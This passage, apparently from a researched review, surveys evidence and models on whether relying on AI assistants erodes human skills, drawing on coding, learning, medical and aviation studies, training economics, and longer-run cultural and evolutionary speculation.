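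The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. Recordings of the AI group's screens showed six ways of using the assistant.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
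| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Those who delegated everything saved two and a half minutes compared with those who asked only about concepts. Each row includes few people, and everyone chose their own approach, so the scores may partly reflect how well people could already program. The randomised comparison between the two halves of the sample is much stronger evidence.

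*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured people's ability to solve logic puzzles before and after a period when some of them could get help. The analysis covered 124 adults, who had to put six objects in order according to five rules in each puzzle. They worked alone for about eight minutes, spent 20 minutes in one of three groups, and then worked alone again. One group had no help. People in the other two could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object, but they lost 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in the other for doing so. A solved puzzle earned one point.

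All the groups improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. In the final round, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had had none. The evidence that cheap help slowed improvement is weak by the usual statistical standards. If the effect is real, it resembles the case of the trainees in the table of invented scores, because the people with help still improved.

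Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, while how often they asked did not predict improvement. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers afterwards. The researchers did not assign people to think for longer, so more determined participants may have both worked alone for longer and improved more.

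### When people learn more with AI

In other experiments, AI has helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the rest. On a surprise test a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this gap could be chance (p = 0.068). Part of the earlier gap may come from students who broke the rules during the first test. Leaving out those who admitted doing so reduces it to 0.15 standard deviations.

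Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and they most often asked ChatGPT to explain something. Contractor and Reyes argue that AI can help learning by giving explanations on demand, which make each minute of study more productive, but can also harm it by writing students' essays, which removes a reason to study. About 9 per cent of those who used AI, probably fewer than ten students, had it do the work for them. Graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's in the first session, but their unaided essays a week later were no better.

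The experiment also fixed the time available, and both groups spent about the same amount studying. But students doing homework can stop as soon as the machine has finished it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students took up AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. According to Contractor and Reyes, most of the fall in exam marks came from the students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other students did equally well.

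The best evidence that it matters how people use a tool comes from experiments that steer them towards one way of using it, because the choice is not left to the participants. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, methods such as requiring students to take notes or setting the AI to withhold answers raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of these four, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with unrestricted access later scored lower on unaided tests than students who had no AI, but a version that gave hints written by teachers largely removed this harm. In the fifth experiment, a specially designed tutor taught students no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

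Across 14 studies of AI and learning, Contractor and Reyes estimate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those studies used tools that teachers or researchers had adapted for teaching. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, also tested AI that instructors had designed for their own students. Contractor and Reyes's average therefore describes AI as a teaching aid, and people who use AI to get work done have a different aim. In another experiment they cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps lawyers need to know what a good draft looks like before they can learn from one written by AI.

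People are poor judges of how much they learn with AI. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had worked without AI how much using it would have raised the scores they got a week later. The students guessed 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain.

### Doctors and pilots

None of these experiments tests whether skilled people get worse at their own jobs. The most discussed evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to highlight suspicious areas on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19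 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

The drop in adenoma detection is large enough to matter to patients, and it remained when the researchers allowed for age and sex. Age was important to account for because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients over 60, according to HMP Global Learning Network. But the researchers did not assign doctors at random or follow a group that never had the software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects objections that other doctors published. The two sets of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera. The average number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly. However, advanced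 growths are rarer, so 1,443 procedures might not be enough to reveal a decline in their detection.

The figures would also look the same if the doctors could still recognise adenomas but searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing them out. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that over-reliance was probably part of the explanation. Showing the same doctors recorded procedures after a month without the software would help to determine whether they had lost skill or become less careful. By contrast, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) followed only six doctors but concluded that training with such software improved the quality of their later colonoscopies.

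Aviation has the longest record on this question. Fitts and colleagues were already worried in 1951 about pilots who relied on the autopilot. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues at NASA tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments properly, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of hand-flying, such as keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and noticing that an instrument had failed. The experiment did not measure how skilled the pilots had been earlier in their careers. If the pattern is general, it is discouraging for office work, where AI takes over the thinking and the work involves little manual skill.

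Accidents are poor evidence of lost skill. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft and crashed. They were out of practice at flying by hand at high altitude, but they were also flying at night, near a storm, with unreliable instruments. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes more generally that the events that interrupt automation often make the task harder too, so a bad result may come from lost skill or from the harder task.

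### The skills that supervision needs

A doctor needs the old skill when working without the software, while someone who supervises AI agents needs it to judge their work. Approving that work may exercise the skill very little, a problem Bainbridge had already seen in factory operators. Staff at Anthropic described a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken.

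Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared they were losing the knowledge that comes from solving a problem slowly. Someone who looks for a fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns how the whole system works along the way, whereas Claude goes straight to the fault. One security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented but inexperienced colleague might suggest, and it took experience to recognise the danger. One senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, and would worry more if they were earlier in their career.

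Others were not worried. One accepted that their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if they needed to. Another objected that people who fear getting rusty assume programming will one day go back to how it was. That is a fair objection if people never have to write code by hand again, but they would still need to judge code. Several engineers said they were learning faster because they could try more ideas and work in areas they had previously avoided.

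These are opinions that people gave their employer under their own names, and nobody tested their skills. They also date from when models were much weaker than they are now. The engineers can still describe which skills are fading because they learned to program before the agents arrived. The coding sessions in which experts outperformed novices don't show whether the novices were becoming experts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Data on AI use at work show people using skills they already have, while only controlled studies measure whether new skills are forming, and those studies are small.

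### From half an hour to a career

A short experiment may overstate the harm to skills, because people who have just lost a tool are annoyed and out of rhythm, and that may pass. It may also miss most of a slow decline. Suppose, using an invented rate, that when people practise less, their skill falls towards a lower level, closing 2 per cent of the remaining gap each month. They would suffer 2 per cent of the eventual loss after one month and 52 per cent after three years. A 20-minute experiment would not detect the decline. Nobody has measured the real rate for the work that people now give to AI agents.

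The experiments support the narrower claim that people learn less from a piece of work when a machine produces the answer than when they produce it themselves, and that the difference shows up as soon as they work alone. It is reasonable to expect these losses to add up if somebody delegates most of their work for years. But people at work also learn from colleagues, from mistakes they have to deal with later and from the tasks they don't delegate, none of which a laboratory session includes.

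The evidence over longer periods is thinner. The Chinese school data cover two and a half years, but the students chose whether to use AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes an experiment in which people checked claims with AI over several weeks. They became less accurate at judging new claims just after using it, but the experiment had no comparison group without AI. The colonoscopy study covers six months, and none of these studies shows how a professional's skills change over five years.

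*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes a study that could test whether delegating work weakens people's skills. An organisation would give a checking tool to its teams in random order, so that at any moment some teams had used it for longer than others. Researchers would measure everyone's skill beforehand and hide known errors in the work. At intervals, they would take the tool away and count how many of the errors each team found. They would also record how quickly people recovered, to distinguish a lost skill from a brief adjustment. In a law firm, for example, they would plant faulty summaries among the real ones and count how many each solicitor caught without software.

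### Keeping people in practice

The simplest way to protect these skills is for people to attempt the work before they see the machine's version. The solicitor would read a deed, write down the rights of way she found, then compare her list with the AI's summary. This keeps her in practice, shows the firm how well she works alone, and provides an independent check on the AI. But if reading a deed from scratch takes 45 minutes and checking a summary takes 15, doing this for five deeds adds two and a half hours a week, enough time to check ten more summaries.

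Wu and colleagues recommend interfaces that prompt users to make a first attempt, delay help or give only part of the answer, but they did not test any of these. The closest evidence is from the teaching experiments in which an AI that withheld answers did less harm. But users tend to find such designs less convenient and can usually switch to an assistant that answers immediately.

People can schedule time to practise without the machine, which avoids slowing down every task. Bainbridge suggested this for factory operators, and some of Anthropic's engineers do it informally by occasionally solving a problem they know Claude could handle. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, after finding more errors in manual handling. American airline pilots must also make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days.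 No comparable figure exists for reading deeds or reviewing code, because nobody has measured how much practice people need to keep those skills. Trainees would need proper teaching first, because practice can't restore what they never learned.

A third approach leaves the assistant unrestricted and shows people how they are using it. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 British adults, who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if asked. One group had no AI and another had only the assistant. A third group had the assistant and received feedback after each problem, which described how they had used it, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to watch in their own understanding. A fourth group had the assistant and earned ten points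 for a correct answer found alone or with general guidance, five after asking for an intermediate result and one after asking for the whole answer. A fifth group had the assistant with both feedback and points.

| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Test problems solved unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
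| Assistant and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Both results are shaky because Maier and colleagues tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. Under the stricter test that most researchers use, both would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Feedback seems to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. People who had asked for one full answer asked for the next one too in 70 per cent of cases without feedback and 56 per cent with it.

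The points had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on the test. They made people use the assistant less for everything, which may have discouraged questions that would have taught them something.

People with the assistant did not score significantly lower than people without AI, unlike in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin. Fewer than 40 per cent of the people with the assistant alone ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61 per cent of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used it mainly to get one. Having to ask explicitly for a full answer may have been enough to make many people try the problem first. Because the assistant alone did little harm, the feedback had little to prevent, and the people who received it did about as well as those who had worked without AI.

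A firm could give its solicitors similar feedback from its own records, such as how many summaries each approved without opening the deed. People in the experiment saw such messages for a few minutes, and nobody has tested whether they would still read them after a year.

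## What could happen to human capacities over generations?

A solicitor who is out of practice at reading deeds can relearn the skill from a colleague who kept it up. That becomes much harder once everyone in the office has learned the job from a machine's summaries, because nobody there can teach it. The same could happen to a whole profession. Over longer periods, people could also pass on different abilities through schools, habits and, eventually, genes.

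| Channel | Rough timescale | What would change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of new workers | Years to a few decades | Who has enough experience to check the machines | Less junior hiring at some firms and short experiments on learning, but no long follow-up |
| Education and culture | Decades | What schools teach and what adults expect to do for themselves | Historical parallels, and good data on one board game |
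| Genes | Thousands of years or more | Inherited abilities | None that concerns AI |

### How people become experienced

In the model of verification from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a check costs less when the checker has more experience. Catalini, Hui and Wu also model where that experience comes from. They treat it as a stock, $S_{nm}$, which learning adds to and time wears away:

$$\dot S_{nm}=\delta\,T_e^{\gamma}\,(T_m+\sigma T_{sim})^{1-\gamma}-d\,S_{nm}.$$

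$T_e$ is time spent on formal study, $T_m$ on routine work and $T_{sim}$ on practising with simulated cases. The number *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the simulation resembles real work. *δ* is the speed of learning, *d* is the rate at which experience fades, and *γ* is the weight of theory, as opposed to practice, in the job.

Firms give routine work to machines because machines do it more cheaply. People then spend less time on that work, so fewer of them acquire the experience they would need to check the machines. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the Missing Junior Loop.

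Study can't easily make up for the missing work, because the formula multiplies the two. Suppose machines take over four-fifths of trainees' routine work and nobody offers simulated practice. In a job that people learn mostly by doing, with *γ* = 0.3, trainees learn at about a third of the old rate and would need 43 times as much study to get back to it. In a job that rests mostly on theory, with *γ* = 0.7, they learn at 62 per cent of the old rate, and doubling their study would restore it. Nobody has measured *γ* for reading deeds or reviewing code.

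A simpler version of the equation shows how slowly the damage would appear:

$$\dot S_{nm}=T_m+T_{sim}-d\,S_{nm},\qquad S_{nm}^{*}=\frac{T_m+T_{sim}}{d}.$$

Experience settles at a level, $S_{nm}^{*}$, equal to the share of working time spent on routine work divided by the share of experience lost each year. In a profession that spends half its time on routine work and loses 10 per cent of its experience each year, that level is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. If machines cut routine work to a tenth of people's time, experience falls towards 1. After one year it is still 4.6 and a check costs only 8 per cent more than before, so a firm that looked only at the first year would see almost nothing wrong. After ten years experience is about 2.5 and a check costs twice as much as it did originally. Eventually a check costs five times as much.

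To stay at 5, the profession would have to spend 0.4 of its time on simulated practice, with each hour replacing an hour of lost work. Catalini, Hui and Wu are hopeful about simulated practice because AI can generate realistic cases suited to each learner. They also note that it turns "learning while earning" into "paying to practice". A trainee who summarises real deeds earns the firm some money, while one who summarises invented deeds earns it nothing and may then leave for a competitor.

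The equation assumes that time spent checking a machine's work adds nothing to $S_{nm}$, and the gloomy result depends heavily on this assumption. If an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of routine work, and people spent all their freed time checking, experience would settle at 3 instead of 1. The short experiments on learning with AI suggest that people learn less when a machine produces the answer, but not that they learn nothing.

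In a study published in 2019, the management researcher Matthew Beane compared how trainees at American teaching hospitals learned open and robotic surgery. In an open operation the surgeon needs help, so trainees take part. A surgical robot lets one surgeon do nearly everything from a console, and many trainees mostly watched. A minority became good anyway by spending long hours on simulators, studying recordings and taking on cases with less supervision than they were supposed to have. Trainees could still become competent surgeons, but with robots this depended more on unusual determination.

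### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini, Hui and Wu give the name Codifier's Curse to a related problem among people who already have the experience. Their equation for the growth of usable knowledge has two parts:

$$\dot K_{total}=\delta\,(A+K_{IP})(T_{nm}+T_m)_{R\&D}+\beta\,T_{nm}.$$

The first part is deliberate research, which builds on public knowledge $A$ and private data $K_{IP}$ with productivity *δ*. The second is a by-product of experts' work, where $T_{nm}$ is the time they spend steering and checking, and *β* is the rate at which software captures what they do. A solicitor's corrections train the software, as the warehouse manager's did when she overruled its proposals. Capturing more knowledge lowers the cost of automation, so each correction slightly reduces the number of cases that need the solicitor.

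Experts could refuse to let anyone record their corrections, but they would have to refuse together. Suppose a software company offers each of ten solicitors £5,000 for their records, and each will lose £20,000 in future fees once the software has learned from any one of the others. They would all be better off if everybody refused than if everybody accepted. But a solicitor who expects a colleague to accept will lose the £20,000 anyway, so she is better off taking the £5,000.

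Catalini, Hui and Wu go too far in concluding that the automation of experts proceeds "inevitably". A professional body could set terms for the use of its members' records, and changes in laws, buildings and ways of cheating keep producing new cases for experts to handle. The outcome depends on whether software takes over old problems faster than new ones arise. The paper does not estimate either rate, and it leaves this feedback out of its core model to keep the mathematics manageable.

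Hiring figures alone can't confirm the Missing Junior Loop, since a firm that takes on half as many trainees might train each of them better. A stronger test would follow people who enter a profession over the next ten years, record how much routine work each one did, and later give them all the same unaided task with planted faults. If the argument is right, people who did less routine work will catch fewer faults, and good simulated practice will close the gap. If people who trained mainly by checking catch just as many, the argument fails for that profession. For the Codifier's Curse, researchers could check whether tasks with detailed records of expert corrections are automated sooner than equally difficult tasks without them.

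### Smith's pin-makers

People feared that the division of labour harms workers long before computers existed. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) by praising a workshop in which ten people, each doing one or two steps, made 48,000 pins a day. One untrained person working alone could hardly have made 20. Late in the book, he wrote that someone who spends a lifetime performing a few simple operations never has to think a way round a difficulty, and becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". He thought this harmed people's judgement about both their private lives and the interests of their country.

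Smith's remedy was public schooling. He thought the state should set up a school in every parish or district, with fees that a labourer could afford, to teach reading, writing and arithmetic along with some geometry and mechanics. It could also require people to pass an examination before they set up in a trade. Smith did not expect employers to provide any of this, and he did not propose giving up the division of labour.

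Smith's argument does not apply neatly to people who delegate to AI. The pin-maker had one narrow task, while a person who directs agents may deal with a dozen subjects in a day. Smith believed that varied problems kept the mind active, so by his reasoning the warehouse manager who weighs costs against the packers' evenings might become sharper. But someone who approves 500 account closures in an afternoon is doing repetitive work much like the pin-maker's.

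Schools still teach arithmetic, although every phone has a calculator, because parents and governments decided that children should learn it. People will face the same kind of decision about whether schools in 2050 should teach children to write an essay or read a contract unaided, and they are likely to base it partly on what the adults around them still do. If few adults write without help, fewer parents may insist that their children learn to. This is speculation, since no country has had capable AI assistants for even one full school career.

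### Minds made partly of tools

The philosopher Andy Clark doubts that relying on tools is a loss. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that people are by nature builders of "hybrid thinking systems" that combine the brain with things outside it. *Becoming human in the age of AI*, which draws on the archaeology of thought, makes a related claim, that the same adaptability that let *Homo sapiens* settle every continent will also shape how people change alongside AI.

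Clark has defended a version of this view since 1998, when he and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. Otto looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role for him as memory does for other people. On this view, testing a programmer without an AI assistant is a bit like testing a mathematician without paper, and may not measure the ability that matters.

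Otto's notebook had features that an AI agent may lack. It was always with him, he trusted it automatically, and he had accepted each entry when he wrote it down. An agent's report may contain things that its user has never considered, and the company that runs the agent can change or withdraw it. Clark's view is also hard to reconcile with the need for verification. If the solicitor and her summarising software make up one thinking system, somebody outside that system still has to find its mistakes.

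The best evidence that people can gain from a superior machine comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later examined more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose after such programs appeared. Players also began to make more previously unrecorded moves, and these were now better than the old ones.

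Some of this improvement may be memorised openings. Another study, of professional games from 2015 to 2019, found the largest gains early in the game, where players can prepare in advance. But Go players who study with the machine still compete without it, in front of an audience, and every game ends with a clear result. Most office work doesn't require people to perform alone in this way. A trainee solicitor who uses AI has its help on real cases as well as in training, and may wait 12 years to find out whether the work was sound. The Go data also cover only professionals, so they show that the best players improved but not what happened to everyone else.

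### A model of growth and decline

Smith and Clark could both be right about different uses of a tool. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, built a model that can produce either result. It follows two abilities that psychologists distinguish. Fluid intelligence, *X*, is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, *Y*, is accumulated knowledge and skill. Both use the scale of IQ tests, where 100 is average. Without AI, they change each year as follows:

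$$\frac{dX}{dt}=8.37-0.244X+0.125Y,\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=2.13-0.155Y+0.161X.$$

In the model, reasoning (fluid ability) and knowledge (crystallised ability) each fade in proportion to their own level. Reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, and knowledge helps them reason. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the numbers so that a typical adult's fluid score falls from 100 at age 20 to about 88 at 60, while the crystallised score rises from 100 to about 105. Both scores then settle close to those later values.

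AI enters by changing the four coefficients that multiply *X* and *Y*. If $\beta_i$ is one of them, its new value is

$$\hat\beta_i=\beta_i+\omega_i\,\frac{R^4}{R^4+1},\qquad R=\frac{Z}{C}.$$

*Z* is the capability of the machines and *C* is the person's combined score. The number $\omega_i$ sets the direction and maximum size of AI's effect on that coefficient. The fourth power keeps the effect small while machines are well behind people and makes it grow quickly as the machines catch up. The effect is 6 per cent of its maximum when *R* is 0.5, half when *R* is 1, and 94 per cent when *R* is 2. Jolakoski and colleagues used a 2025 benchmark of a leading model to calculate an *R* of 0.54, which puts the effect at 8 per cent of its maximum.

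Machine capability also depends on people. It moves quickly to a ceiling of $K_0+0.22X+0.31Y$, where $K_0$ is the part that does not depend on human ability.

Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster, by up to a fraction *n* of the normal rate, because people use it less. Suppose it also strengthens the step from reasoning to knowledge, by up to a fraction *p*, because a good explanation helps people learn more from the thinking they do. If *p* is smaller than *n*, both abilities end up lower than without AI. If *p* is more than 1.89 times *n*, both end up higher. In between, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. The 1.89 is the product of the two fading rates in the equations above, divided by the product of the two supporting rates. With *n* at 0.5 and $K_0$ at zero, the results are as follows.

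| Strengthening of learning (*p*) | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

The model can also lose its stable level altogether when AI weakens the step from reasoning to knowledge severely enough, as it might if people got answers without thinking about them. With a maximum weakening of 1.5 times the normal strength, both abilities settle at lower levels until $K_0$ reaches about 12. Beyond that, they keep falling, because a person's declining scores raise *R* even if the machines stay the same, and a higher *R* weakens learning further. Recovery from a setback also slows as $K_0$ approaches this threshold, taking about 28 years when $K_0$ is two points below it and 431 years when it is very close.

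In a stranger case, AI makes knowledge weaken reasoning instead of strengthening it, and both abilities rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years. But reasoning swings between 9 and 43 on the IQ scale, which is implausibly low for working adults. Jolakoski and colleagues found no cycles when they kept both scores between 40 and 140.

These results follow from the model's assumptions and should not count as forecasts. Jolakoski and colleagues varied the $\omega_i$ because nobody has the data to estimate them, so the model cannot show whether real use of AI belongs in the first row of the table or the last. The point at which a collapse becomes possible also depends on the share of knowledge people would keep without active reasoning. The main version sets that share at 13 per cent, but ageing data cannot determine it. If it were 30 per cent, AI would have to weaken learning about half as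 much again before a collapse became possible. The results are also sensitive to how machine capability is measured. Dropping two memory tests from the benchmark raises AI's present effect from 8 to 21 per cent of its maximum.

The model also describes one adult between 20 and 60, with no children, schools or teachers. Applying it to generations means assuming that each cohort starts at the same skill level of 100. If parents and schools with weaker skills produced 20-year-olds who started lower, the decline could build up over time. Good AI teaching could have the opposite effect. Jolakoski and colleagues suggest linking many individuals through shared schools and institutions, which would begin to address this limitation.

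### What selection could do to genes

Genetic change is the slowest and most speculative way human capacities could change. Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, published a paper on it in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in 2024 and summarised the paper in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. He warned that predicting both evolution and technology carries a "very strong possibility of being wrong".

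Brooks uses the domestication of dogs as a model for how AI could change people. Around 30,000 years ago some wolves began to live near people, who chased away or killed the more nervous and aggressive ones. The calmer wolves left more offspring, though nobody was trying to breed a pet. AI could likewise change people without anyone intending it, if it affects who survives and has children.

Human brains might become smaller. Brooks argues that they have already shrunk over recent millennia because writing and shared knowledge reduced how much each person has to remember. AI might continue the trend. Smaller heads would make birth safer, and people could still do remarkable things as long as they had access to the machines. However, the past shrinkage is disputed. A 2021 study dated it to about 3,000 years ago, but a 2022 reanalysis found no such decline.

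Brooks also considers how a mutually beneficial relationship can become parasitic. He thinks this happened with social media platforms, which began by connecting people and ended up taking their time and sleep. If AI products became parasitic enough to affect who has children, people might evolve more resistance to them. AI companions might make later generations warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or more content to live alone.

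*Pan-Evo*, a paper on the evolution of information, concludes that the same selection against burdensome brain functions could take thousands of generations to have much effect, because the relevant gene variants are usually rare and recessive. A recessive variant affects only people who inherit two copies. If the variant makes up 1 per cent of the copies of a gene, only one person in 10,000 has two copies of it. If those people have 1 per cent more children than others, the variant would need about 5,000 generations, or 125,000 years, to double to 2 per cent.

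Selection could work faster on brain size, which many common variants probably affect. If parents' brains were on average a hundredth of a standard deviation smaller than those of their generation as a whole, and their children inherited half of that difference, average brain size would fall by one standard deviation in 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Even this assumes steady pressure in one direction. *Pan-Evo* names two pressures, the energy a large brain uses and the danger of giving birth to a baby with a large head. Plentiful food and Caesarean sections have already weakened both in rich countries.

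A partnership with machines could change more quickly if families inherited the machines too. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that people and AI devices could together become a new unit for natural selection to act on. Genes already make children resemble their parents, and the devices would need only a rule that a child's device starts with the algorithms from the parents' devices. Selection would then favour combinations of person and device that left more descendants. No society has adopted such a rule. An article from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), compares the idea with the origin of complex cells, when free-living bacteria became the energy-producing parts of larger cells and lost most of their genes and the ability to live alone.

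### When minds can be copied

Thought Economics quotes Nick Bostrom as calling social and technological change a much stronger force than biological evolution at present. His 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes selection that would not be limited by the time children take to grow up. It assumes that engineers can one day run a human mind as software, which nobody can do now.

A mind that existed as software could buy abilities as separate modules, such as one to do its accounts, one to put its thoughts into words and one to manage its life according to its goals. Modules that serve millions of customers might do each job better and more cheaply than the mind's own faculties. Minds that replaced their faculties would then have more money to pay for copies of themselves, while those that kept them would be doing so for pleasure, as some people grow their own vegetables. After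 enough rounds of copying, most of the economy might belong to efficient bundles of modules. Bostrom feared that none of these bundles would be conscious, so that a rich and complicated society would contain nobody whose life mattered.

Selection among copied minds could be much faster than selection on genes. Suppose pared-down minds start as 1 per cent of the population and multiply 1 per cent faster than other minds in each round of copying. They would make up half the population after about 460 rounds, which would take more than 11,000 years if a round is a human generation, but about 38 years if it is a month.

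Bostrom also described a milder scenario, in which competition could remove humour, music, dancing and play even from minds that have not been split into specialised parts. These activities may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake displays of ability, and such displays would be wasted effort if future minds could inspect one another's abilities directly.

He acknowledged that this outcome might be avoided if the most efficient design turned out to be a mind with all its faculties joined together, roughly as people have them. The recent history of AI gives this some support, because one general model with many roles has often done better than a set of narrow ones. But that doesn't show that an efficient general system would resemble a person or have experiences. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to think the outcome would at least be delayed. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expected engineers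 to copy whole brains long before they understood them well enough to take them apart, so the first software minds would be recognisably human.

If neither reply holds, Bostrom thought the only dependable protection would be enough global coordination at the highest level to stop the most efficient minds from crowding out the rest, for example by taxing them to support ways of life that people value. Careful individuals can't solve this problem alone, and the same is true when rival groups might give up control to win a race.

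### Abilities that people would keep anyway

Competition is only one reason to have an ability. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a world where machines could do every useful thing better. Many activities that seem likely to survive in such a world turn out to depend on people wanting their results. Some people who say they enjoy going to the gym would stop if a pill kept them equally fit. Shopping would lose much of its point if software could predict what the shopper would like best.

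Some people would still climb, sing or solve puzzles for the sake of doing so. People can also invent a purpose by accepting a rule, as golfers do when they agree to use a club instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Some acts, such as keeping a promise or honouring a family tradition, count only if a particular person does them. John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) puts games at the centre of a good life after work, because they give people room for skill, achievement and friendship even if nobody needs the result.

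On these accounts, people would probably keep up music, sport, cooking, conversation and many crafts. But a skill can survive even if most people lose it. Horse riding was once an ordinary way to travel and is now a sport, though the best riders are very good. Go may be changing in the same way, with professionals getting stronger while other people have no particular reason to improve.

Pleasure or tradition keeps people practising only some of the abilities that a goal-setter uses. Someone who cooks for pleasure can still judge a meal made by a machine. But few people read title deeds, audit budgets or check safety cases for fun, and no tradition requires them to. A society that wants enough people who can still do those things will probably have to pay to teach them, as Smith proposed for the pin-makers.
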